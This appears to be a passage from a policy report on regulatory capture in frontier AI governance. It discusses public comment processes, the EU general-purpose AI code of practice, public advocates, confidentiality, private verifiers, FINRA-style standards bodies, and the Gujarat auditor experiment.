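Participation affects incentives mainly through the courts. In notice and comment, an agency publishes a draft rule with its reasoning, anyone may respond in writing, and the agency then issues a final rule. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee 2019) explains that the public has a right to participate but not to influence the result. However, a court may overturn a rule if the agency fails to respond properly to the comments. Suppose a draft contains an exemption worth $500 million to one developer. If a rival's objection creates a 40 percent chance that a court will remove the exemption, its expected value falls to $300 million, and the developer has less reason to pay for it.

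The agency can also hear from the public through hearings, citizen panels and petitions. Hearings reach people who would never write a legal comment. Companies cannot easily pack a panel of randomly chosen citizens, although whoever chooses the experts who brief the panel could still bias it. Petitions let outsiders ask for rules that the agency has not proposed, which matters if the industry wants no rules at all.

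### Information capture

Open procedures can also help the industry. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can control a rule by supplying more information than anyone else can handle. The law requires an agency to consider every comment, however long or technical. Companies therefore have good reason to raise every possible point, because any point the agency neglects might later win them a lawsuit. As the record grows, groups with little money can no longer afford to read it and drop out. Officials then hear mostly from the industry, even if they are determined to be fair.

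Wagner calls this information capture. It can happen without any company intending it, so it does not always meet Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires intent. She calls the underlying problem filter failure. Agencies put almost no limits on the length of comments, whereas courts limit the length of written arguments, which forces each side to choose its best points.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) later tested part of this theory in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. They chose the EPA partly because it had a reputation for resisting gifts, job offers and other traditional routes to capture. Before publishing each draft rule, the EPA averaged 84 informal contacts with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. During the comment period, industry submitted 81 percent of the comments.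 It commented on every rule, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half.

The EPA then made an average of 13 significant changes to each draft, and 83 percent of them weakened the rule. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule but more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56.

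These results probably make the evidence of industry influence look stronger than it is. The researchers assumed that industry was behind every change that weakened a rule, and they could not reliably tell large changes from small ones. Their coders also disagreed often enough to make some of the counts doubtful. The EPA may have proposed stricter limits than it wanted because it expected to have to weaken them. In some cases the industry may have been right, for instance if existing equipment could not meet a limit. The figures on access before the draft are more reliable because they come from the EPA's own records, although the EPA did not have to log every contact.

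Public interest groups had more success in getting the rules written at all. The EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court orders, after lawsuits over missed deadlines. The researchers believe that public interest groups brought these suits. Such suits cost little because the court only has to decide whether the law set a deadline and whether the agency missed it. If Congress feared that the AI industry would persuade the new agency to do nothing, it could similarly set a deadline for each safety rule and let outsiders sue if the agency missed it.

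The contacts before publication also suggest that an AI agency should start logging meetings when it begins work on a rule. If it waits until it publishes a draft, its staff may already have spent a year learning about the problem from the companies. To limit the volume of comments, Congress could let the agency set a page limit and ignore most appendices. Wagner would go further and have courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups had taken part, which would give officials a reason to seek out opposing groups that were missing. *Loper Bright* now limits how far courts can defer.

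### Whose comments change the rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) provides the best-known evidence that agencies listen more to business. It analysed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business comments had an important influence on the final rules, but other comments did not. Businesses also had more influence when they wrote a larger share of the comments. They submitted 57 percent of the comments in the sample, while public interest groups submitted 6 percent.

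Those rules attracted little public attention, but a rule about frontier AI might attract a great deal. In a later study of 36 Department of Transportation rules, however, Susan Webb Yackee reports that businesses took part heavily and seemed to influence some rules but did not dominate. Comments from state and local governments may have helped by giving officials another source of information. States such as California, which now have AI laws and staff to enforce them, could do the same for a federal AI agency.

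Fewer opposing groups seem to take part when financial rules are complex. Yackee cites Stefano Pagliari and Kevin Young, who found that fewer types of participants commented on financial rules as the rules became more technical. Another study found that organisations whose employees had closer ties to the Securities and Exchange Commission were more likely to comment on its rules. Both studies measure who took part, which is weaker evidence of influence than a change in a rule. Kimberly Krawiec studied regulators' logs of meetings about the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. She found that financial companies, their trade groups and their lawyers accounted for roughly nine in ten of the meetings.

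Small groups can partly compensate by working together. The Niskanen Center's *How bureaucrats make good policy* describes research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies changed their rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. An AI safety group might therefore have more influence by writing one comment with a doctors' association and a trade union than by commenting separately.

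### Who brings evidence on AI

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study published in November, did not find AI companies overwhelming officials with technical sources, as we would expect if information capture worked through comments. It examined 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, selected from a search of the federal government's official journal for terms such as "large language model". Each was closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

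These notices drew 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about 80 percent of them from individuals. They also removed mass-produced letters and extra attachments, which left 2,664. They used a language model to find every citation in these comments and recorded whether each one led to a research article, a legal source, a government document or some other website. In a check against hand-labelled comments, about four-fifths of the citations the model extracted were correct. The researchers then used statistical models to compare types of commenter, adjusting for comment length and for repeated comments by the same organisation.

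The table shows the number of citations in a comment relative to a business's comment of the same length. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
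| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |

Businesses mostly cited websites. They cited research articles 83 percent less often and legal sources 94 percent less often. Trade groups, which often represent the same businesses, cited far more legal sources, so companies may be leaving the legal work to their associations.

Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. They found no reliable difference. About 56 percent of commenters cited themselves at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. About 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed,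 and again no type of commenter stood out. Preprints made up 64 percent of businesses' citations to their own work, compared with 39 percent for universities, though the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

The researchers interpret the results using two terms from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice to a preferred policy, while an honest broker uses it to keep several options open. The researchers see civil society groups as closer to honest brokers, because these groups cited every kind of source, and businesses as closer to issue advocates. A count of citations gives limited support for this interpretation, because a campaign group can cite 50 papers that all support one policy, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources.

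The study concludes more firmly that public comments alone do not seem to give AI companies an information advantage. But this does not refute most of Wagner's argument. A developer's most valuable information is about its own models, and there is often no published source to cite for it. The analysis also adjusts for length, whereas Wagner is partly concerned about how long companies' submissions are. Many of the notices only asked for information, so companies had less at stake than they would with a binding rule. Companies can also make their case in meetings, which a count of footnotes does not cover.

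Supplying evidence does not guarantee influence. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of the times an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to show a court that they had considered them.

People who don't belong to an organisation are the hardest for an agency to reach. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared government consultations on AI in three countries. In Australia, individuals sent 36 percent of the responses and companies 24 percent. In another country, academics sent 57.5 percent and civil society organisations only 4 percent. The mix of respondents varied with how each government asked for comments, so an agency has some control over whom it hears from.

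### The EU's code of practice

The European Union recently experimented with participation on an unusually large scale. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, but lawmakers added those duties late and left many details open. They therefore called for a code of practice, which companies could sign and follow to show that they were complying. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), industry significantly shaped the code.

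In principle, almost anyone with a stake could help write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, companies that build on their models, civil society, copyright holders and academics. Nearly 1,000 participants joined four working groups, each led by independent experts. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that participants could comment in each round of meetings or in writing within two weeks. Model providers could do all of this and were also invited to separate workshops with the experts writing the code.

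The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that these workshops gave the providers privileged access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says 15 American companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. In the larger meetings, other participants had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones the officials should answer. They could not unmute themselves and could react to speakers only with emojis. Insiders said other participants never received minutes of the provider workshops, despite a promise to share them. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

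The Commission rejected the complaint. "No one received any 'structural favouring'," a spokesperson said, adding that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own explanation that providers had the workshops in addition to the general meetings because the code was mainly addressed to them. Providers know how they test their models and would have to follow the code, which is a reasonable argument for giving them extra access but does not explain why others could not read the minutes.

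Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. It was right about the numbers, but a thousand people who can each submit a question may have less influence than one company with an hour of the drafters' time. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as inclusive, while noting that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. An organisation with only one person following the whole code would have struggled even with equal access.

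The strongest evidence of influence concerns discrimination. In confidential papers that the campaigners obtained, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that large-scale illegal discrimination become an optional risk, one that providers would not always have to assess. The third draft made the change. Under the three-part test, this shows that the industry sought the change and that the text moved in that direction, but not that the request was the cause or that the public lost by it. The AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of the special capabilities of the most powerful models, and the drafters may have decided that much weaker models can discriminate just as badly. If they had published the companies' papers and their own reasons, outsiders could have judged this for themselves.

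The code's voluntary status also gave the companies leverage that no rule about meetings could remove. Drafters needed the largest providers to sign, and Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. Meta still refused to sign the final version. When the code came out in July 2025, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. She meant this as a reason for companies to sign, but critics could cite it as evidence of capture.

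The campaigners also raised concerns about the consultants who helped run the process. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported their complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in the year the drafting began. An expert in public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. But the consultants reportedly summarised written comments for the drafters, and a commercial partner of a model provider should not do that work, because it can determine which objections the drafters read.

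A similar dispute continues over the technical standards for high-risk AI systems. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that only 9 percent of the members of the European committee writing the standards come from civil society. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry into how transparent and inclusive the process is.

### A public advocate inside the process

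One remedy for unequal resources is to pay someone to represent the public. Most American states do this when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. A consumer advocate, with a staff of lawyers and accountants, can demand the company's records, question its witnesses and appeal the decision. An AI advocate could similarly ask why one developer's model passed after three tests when another developer's model needed five.

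The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a stronger version in *Tripartism* (1991). They began from the observation that a regulator and a company often do better by cooperating than by fighting over every breach. The company fixes problems sooner and the regulator saves the cost of going to court. But the trust that makes cooperation possible also makes capture easier. Banning close contact would prevent some capture at the price of losing the benefits. They would instead bring a public interest group into the relationship and give it three powers:

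- access to all the information that the regulator has
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate
- the same right as the regulator to take the company to court

A regulator could then no longer protect a company by declining to act, because the group would know about the breach and could sue. This lowers S in the collusion condition, because the official can no longer promise that the company will escape punishment. The right to sue would be the hardest part to adopt in the United States, where federal courts generally hear suits only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, so a group worried about a catastrophe that has not happened may not qualify.

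Evidence from utilities is encouraging but indirect. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that American regulators tended to allow electricity companies lower profits in states with a consumer advocate. States that create an advocate may already be more sympathetic to consumers, which would explain part of the difference. In insurance, Daniel Schwarcz argues in his chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book that funded consumer representatives can help limit the industry's influence. California has used a different model since 1988. Outside groups can challenge a proposed insurance price, and the insurer must pay the costs of those that contribute substantially to the decision.

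An AI advocate's job would be less clear than that of an advocate for electricity customers. Households broadly agree that they want cheaper electricity, and everyone can see whether the price fell. But an AI advocate focused on catastrophic risk might support a costly test that an advocate for open-source developers would oppose. Congress would have to specify which interest the office represents, or fund more than one office. Success would also be hard to measure, because nobody can know how many disasters a rejected model would have caused.

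The industry could capture the advocate too. If the agency head and the advocate each had an independent 30 percent chance of favouring the industry, the chance that both would do so is only 9 percent. But if one president chose both for the same reasons, that chance could be as high as 30 percent. Someone other than the president should therefore choose the advocate. Many states leave the choice to their attorney general or legislature. The advocate's office would also need a budget that did not depend on the agency's goodwill, and its staff would need the same limits on later industry jobs as the testers.

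Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting several groups compete for the seat, so that one that had grown too friendly with the industry could lose it to a rival. This works only if whoever awards the seat wants a vigorous group, and a captured agency would choose a docile one. Competition may also be weak in practice. In California, most of the money for challenging insurance prices has gone to Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote the law that authorizes the payments. The group may still have served consumers well, but it has an interest in keeping the system as it is.

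### What has to stay secret

Developers can object to many of these proposals by saying their information is confidential. Project DisCo, a blog run by a technology trade association, asked the EU's drafters to protect trade secrets and highly sensitive data. The concern is genuine, because a rival could copy an unusual training method from a published safety report. American officials can also face criminal charges for disclosing trade secrets without authority. Safety is also a reason to keep some details secret, such as the exact questions in a test for biological weapons knowledge.

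But an agency rarely has to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Information | What the agency can publish | Who can see the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with developers | Date, names, employers and subject | A reviewing court |
| Safety tests | What the test measures, the number of runs and the result | The advocate and outside scientists with clearance |
| Model design and training | A general description and the computation used | Agency staff with no ties to a rival |
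| Intelligence reports | The fact that a decision relied on them | The advocate and congressional committees, with clearance |

Publishing the number of runs would have discouraged selective reporting by the developer in the earlier example, which ran a test six times and reported only two passes. Delaying publication can also help, because a weakness in a model may be dangerous to describe until the developer has fixed it. Every decision to withhold information should therefore have an expiry date.

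National security claims are the hardest to check, since officials can use them to hide a favour or a punishment as well as a real threat. When Anthropic's models were suspended without explanation in June 2026, the public could not tell which of these was the reason. The court that approves surveillance of foreign agents poses a similar problem because it normally hears only from the government. Since 2015, Congress has allowed it to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue the other side. An AI agency could use cleared advocates and scientists in the same way.

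These outsiders would still depend on the executive branch, which grants clearances and can revoke them. A statute could require the government to give written reasons for revoking a clearance and let a judge review them. The outsiders would also need permission to say publicly that they disagreed with a decision, even if they could not say why. Outside evaluators who test models for developers need a similar right to publish.

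### Comments written by AI

Mass-produced comments were a problem before chatbots. When the Federal Communications Commission repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted millions of them in the names of real people to support the repeal, and one college student had submitted millions more opposing it.

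Agencies could discount most letters from mass comment campaigns because they were so alike. Tran and colleagues, for example, removed comments whose text was more than 90 percent similar to another's. A language model can now write a million letters that make the same argument with hardly any sentences in common. It can also write technical objections, which are more dangerous because the agency has to answer the significant ones. Information capture used to require a large legal department, but a small company could now produce 500 pages of plausible objections in an afternoon, and a large one could do it for every draft.

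Complaints to the European Ombudsman have already surged as people use chatbots to write them, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, and the Ombudsman has discussed new ways of working with other EU bodies that handle complaints. Some of the extra complaints are presumably good ones from people who could not have written them before. The same tools could help a two-person charity find the clause that matters in a long draft rule, which would reduce the disadvantage that Wagner describes.

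An AI agency should therefore not ban comments written with AI. It could check that commenters are real, require them to disclose who paid for the comment, and answer each distinct argument once, however many people make it. The number of comments would then matter little, as it should, because it is a poor measure of public opinion. The agency would probably need AI to sort and summarize the arguments, and the best models for this come from the companies it regulates. It should use at least two models from competing developers and have its own staff read a random sample of the comments, to check whether the summaries leave out objections to those developers.

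## Independent verifiers and industry-run regulators

An AI agency could leave much of its testing to private organisations, which can pay more than the civil service for scarce engineers and change their tests faster than an agency can rewrite a rule. Wilf-Townsend (2026) adds, in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, that the president can now dismiss the commissioners of a federal agency at will, but not the head of a private auditor.

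A private organisation still depends on whoever pays it and whoever lets it operate. If a developer chooses and pays its own inspector, the industry may not need to capture the agency, because the agency will base its decisions on reports from inspectors who want the industry's business.

### Three ways to move the work

A licensed verifier checks whether a developer meets standards that the government has set. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers retain one.

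In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that the government set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would write their own detailed rules and compete to find cheaper and better methods.

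A self-regulatory organisation makes and enforces rules for a whole industry, usually under a government agency. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers.

| | Licensed verifier | Competing private regulators | Self-regulatory organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually the developer it checks | The developers that choose it | All member companies |
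| Who appoints | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer, from a licensed list | Members elect part of the board |
| Who can dismiss | The developer can switch, and the government can revoke the licence | The developer can switch, and the government can revoke the licence | The board can dismiss managers, and the government may be able to remove directors |

In a regulatory market, the government has to recognise a bad regulator and revoke its licence. It could do this by counting common harms, such as fraud, but catastrophes are too rare for counts to reveal much. Suppose developers under a good private regulator have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a bad one have a 3 percent chance. After five years, the bad regulator would still have an 86 percent chance of a clean record, compared with 95 percent for the good one. The government would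 therefore have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to avoid hiring.

Developers may also prefer whichever regulator is most lenient. In 2007 Countrywide, then one of the largest American mortgage lenders, changed its legal form to make the Office of Thrift Supervision its main regulator. That agency had a reputation for being accommodating, and its budget came from fees on the firms it supervised. Congress abolished it after the financial crisis.

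### Hassabis's proposal and its opponents

The large AI companies disagreed about federal oversight even before Hassabis published his proposal. In May 2026, Semafor reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, had persuaded the White House to put off an executive order on powerful new models. OpenAI supported the order, which would have created some oversight but no licensing.

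In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. The industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Developers of frontier models would at first share them voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the US. Models below the frontier would be exempt.

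Several details of the body's design affect the risk of capture and entrenchment. The body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, so it would decide which companies it covered. It would consult the leading developers on its first tests and later build secret tests of its own. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers. A slowdown might be valuable in an emergency, but an agreement among competitors could also protect the company in the lead. A government agency should have to approve any such agreement and set an end date.

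The idea quickly attracted support. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box among its supporters. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk called it "certainly a good starting point for discussions". Even Sacks, who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a stronger approach, a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration that would have the power from the start to block a model's release. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear plan for making them mandatory. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

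The White House was also interested in a similar body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one that would report to the SEC. Officials then circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

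Trump telephoned Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. Zuckerberg objected to the plan but did not ask Trump to scrap it, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). He argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. If the government had created the body, his argument about appointments might have mattered more than his objections, because a company can tolerate a strict statute if lenient people apply it.

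By early September the White House was still considering two options, a FINRA-style body and a voluntary scheme like Hollywood's film ratings (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia then reportedly persuaded Trump, in separate conversations, to back away from the FINRA-style body. They argued that it would cement the dominance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026).

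Those three companies carried on without the government. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that OpenAI had confirmed the work on 15 September. Two weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they had a name for the body and still intended to model it on FINRA.

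On 29 September Trump and the leading companies signed a voluntary agreement instead. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies promised to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that the idea for the agreement came from a conversation involving Zuckerberg.

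### What the dispute says about the companies

Large AI companies were divided over regulation. The leaders of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX, which are among the richest companies in the world, opposed a body that other rich companies wanted. This counts against the simplest form of the entrenchment argument, in which big companies support regulation because they can afford to comply and small ones cannot.

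It fits a narrower version better, in which a few leading developers want rules that would hold back their closest rivals. The cost of testing can hardly have worried Meta, which expected to invest at least $130 billion in 2026. Tests costing $100 million a year would have been less than 0.1 percent of that. Meta had more reason to fear that competitors would design the tests and decide when its models were ready.

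The opponents also had other interests. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so anything that slows the industry may reduce its sales. Musk praised the proposal in July, and his reported opposition in September may reflect a change of mind about the details or about who would control the body. The rivals expected to lose, which is evidence about their interests but does not show that Hassabis designed the body to hurt them.

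The episode also resembles corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to it. Three executives reportedly sought a change, policy moved in that direction, and their influence is a plausible cause. But the White House was already divided, and Trump was already sceptical of strict regulation. It is unclear whether the public lost. If the three leading developers would have controlled the standards body, abandoning it may have prevented one kind of capture.

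Political donations do not neatly explain the outcome either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025, yet the government dropped a proposal that OpenAI liked.

### What makes FINRA work

FINRA writes rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and settles disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Its by-laws give people from outside the industry more board seats than people from inside it. They also reserve seats for small firms, a rule that an AI body could copy to protect newcomers.

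FINRA's power comes from federal law. In 1938, Congress let brokers' associations register with the SEC, and most brokers who deal with the public now have to belong to FINRA. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules, can change them, hears appeals against its penalties, and can remove its directors for serious misconduct. Congress created a similar arrangement for futures traders under a different agency.

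Training AI models does not by itself bring a company under the SEC's authority. An executive order could encourage developers to join a standards body, but Congress would probably have to pass a law before the body could keep a model off the market. Without such a law, a developer that disliked its test results could leave the body and keep selling its model. Customers or insurers might still require membership, but the companies that most needed supervision would have the strongest reason to find customers who didn't require it.

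A private regulator with real power also faces legal limits. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision. Courts are wary of letting private bodies use government power unsupervised, so a standards body that could block models would need an agency above it. After *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss that agency's leaders at will. A self-regulatory organisation puts some distance between the president and the testers, but the president can still influence it through the agency.

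Kahn cites complaints that FINRA is too easy on the firms that pay for it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over investors. Whistleblowers say it did little about problem brokers at major firms. FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, said that its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

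The most specific complaint is about FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms in the first year. Using public records of customer complaints and other problems, SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises on securities lawsuits, so it has a professional interest in finding misconduct, and one year is a short trial. Still, if 13 firms qualified and none received the label, the rule was doing little to warn investors.

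These complaints are better evidence of leniency than of what causes it. Government agencies also impose fines that large companies can absorb, and FINRA might be cautious because brokers can appeal. A better test would compare how FINRA and the SEC treat similar violations by similar firms. Evidence of capture would be much stronger if FINRA were consistently gentler with the firms that pay the most in fees.

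### The auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some of the best evidence on how to keep private inspectors honest. Heavily polluting factories there had to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement, and published the results in 2013.

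They randomly divided factories into two groups. Factories in one group went on choosing and paying their auditors. In the other group, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

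Under the old system, auditors systematically under-reported pollution. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, although the true level was often above it. Auditors in the new system reported much more accurately and were far less likely to pass factories that broke the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution, especially the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear the regulator.

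Because the factories were divided at random, the new system is the most likely cause of the difference. Some of the same firms worked under both systems, so the auditors did not need better training or equipment to become more honest. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. An AI agency that adopted only the cheapest changes might get little benefit.

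Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A second engineer can check the first one's reading by measuring the same chimney. Two competent verifiers might honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so the agency could not always treat disagreement as evidence of dishonesty.

### Rules for AI verifiers

Random assignment matters because a verifier wants to keep its customers. Suppose a verifier has several clients that are equally profitable. If it reports a serious problem honestly, that client leaves. If it hides the problem and someone finds out, it loses its licence and all its clients. With n clients, honesty pays only if the chance of exposure is greater than

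1/n

A verifier with ten clients would be honest if it faced more than a 10 percent chance of exposure, but with three clients that chance would have to be more than 33 percent. Frontier AI has only a handful of very large developers, so each client would provide a large share of a verifier's income, and the verifier's concern for its reputation would be a weak safeguard. If the agency assigned the clients, a verifier would no longer lose business by reporting honestly.

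The agency could randomly assign each developer a licensed verifier and switch the developer to a new one every two years. It would first have to exclude verifiers with a conflict of interest, such as consulting work for the developer or staff who still own its shares. With only four qualified verifiers, these exclusions might leave one or two to choose from. Congress might have to fund new verifiers before random assignment could work.

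Companies that choose their own inspectors may also resist giving up the choice. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages chose and paid the agencies that rated those bundles. Wilf-Townsend says the financial system's reliance on these agencies contributed to the crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign the agencies instead, but the final law only ordered the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

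A common pool would break the financial link between a developer and its verifier. Developers could pay into the pool in proportion to revenue, and the agency could pay verifiers a fixed fee based on the work required. The agency would have to check that work, because a verifier would receive the same fee however little it did.

The agency could repeat a random sample of tests, as engineers did in Gujarat, or ask a second verifier to repeat them without seeing the first one's results. Where experts might disagree about the answer, it could give verifiers a model with a hidden flaw and see whether they found it. A verifier that missed an obvious flaw would have to explain why, and one that kept missing them would lose its licence.

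Any bonus for verifiers should reward accuracy. If the agency paid them for each problem they found, they would report trivial problems and might keep new developers waiting while they looked for more. A bonus for results that match the repeated tests would discourage both false alarms and missed dangers.

### Separating measurement from decisions

Two writers argued in 2026 that *Slaughter* had strengthened the case for private verifiers. Freedman's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* separates the technical task of measuring a model's dangers from the political task of deciding what to do about them. Congress or an agency would set the acceptable level of risk. Competing verifiers would test models and report to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Elected officials and those who answer to them would decide on fines and suspensions. Freedman has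 a professional interest in the design because he is the chief executive of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification.

Freedman thinks his division of work answers the objection that private bodies would exercise government power, because they would only measure. In practice, the line between measuring and deciding is less clear. If a law bars a model's release until a verifier passes it, the verifier's measurement also decides whether the model can be released. Someone also has to choose how certain a test must be, and a choice between 95 and 99 percent confidence can keep a model off the market.

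Wilf-Townsend is more cautious. He does not expect or want verifiers to be completely independent of the government, because the public needs someone to hold accountable. He argues that a president can direct an agency's work every day, while political influence over a verifier might come only when the government grants or reviews its licence. Long licences and a formal procedure for revoking them would limit that influence further, but would also somewhat reduce public control.

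His argument also covers companies that benefit from political favours. If a few AI developers become national champions, with great wealth and large government contracts, politicians and companies will have many opportunities to trade favours. The economist Luigi Zingales calls the result a "Medici vicious circle", in which companies use market power to gain political power, then use that to gain more market power. An independent verifier could make those favours easier to see.

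The suspension of Anthropic's models in June suggests how much this protection could achieve. The Commerce Department issued its order three days after the models launched, and Anthropic said the order did not detail the security concern. A verifier that had already tested the models could have told the public whether the concern was plausible, but it could not have stopped the order. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the executive branch will keep responsibility for national security reviews, so the most coercive decisions would remain political.

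A president could also pressure the verifiers. Freedman says a verifier that loses its independence should lose its accreditation, but the officials who judge its independence would answer to the president. They might withdraw accreditation from a verifier whose results embarrassed the government. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the government to publish its reasons and have a judge review them before it withdraws accreditation. It could also require the agency to publish a verifier's main findings whenever it makes a decision that goes against them.

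Freedman argues that verifiers would compete to find risks and affordable ways to reduce them. Whether they do depends on who chooses them. Verifiers chosen by developers have a reason to be quick, cheap and agreeable, but they have more reason to be accurate if the agency assigns the work and checks the results. Wilf-Townsend warns that a badly designed private system could easily be worse than a well-structured public agency.

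### State laws and evaluators inside the companies

States have started to use private auditors before Congress has agreed on a system. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act requires large AI companies to develop plans for reducing risk and to undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Wilf-Townsend describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits of frontier developers.

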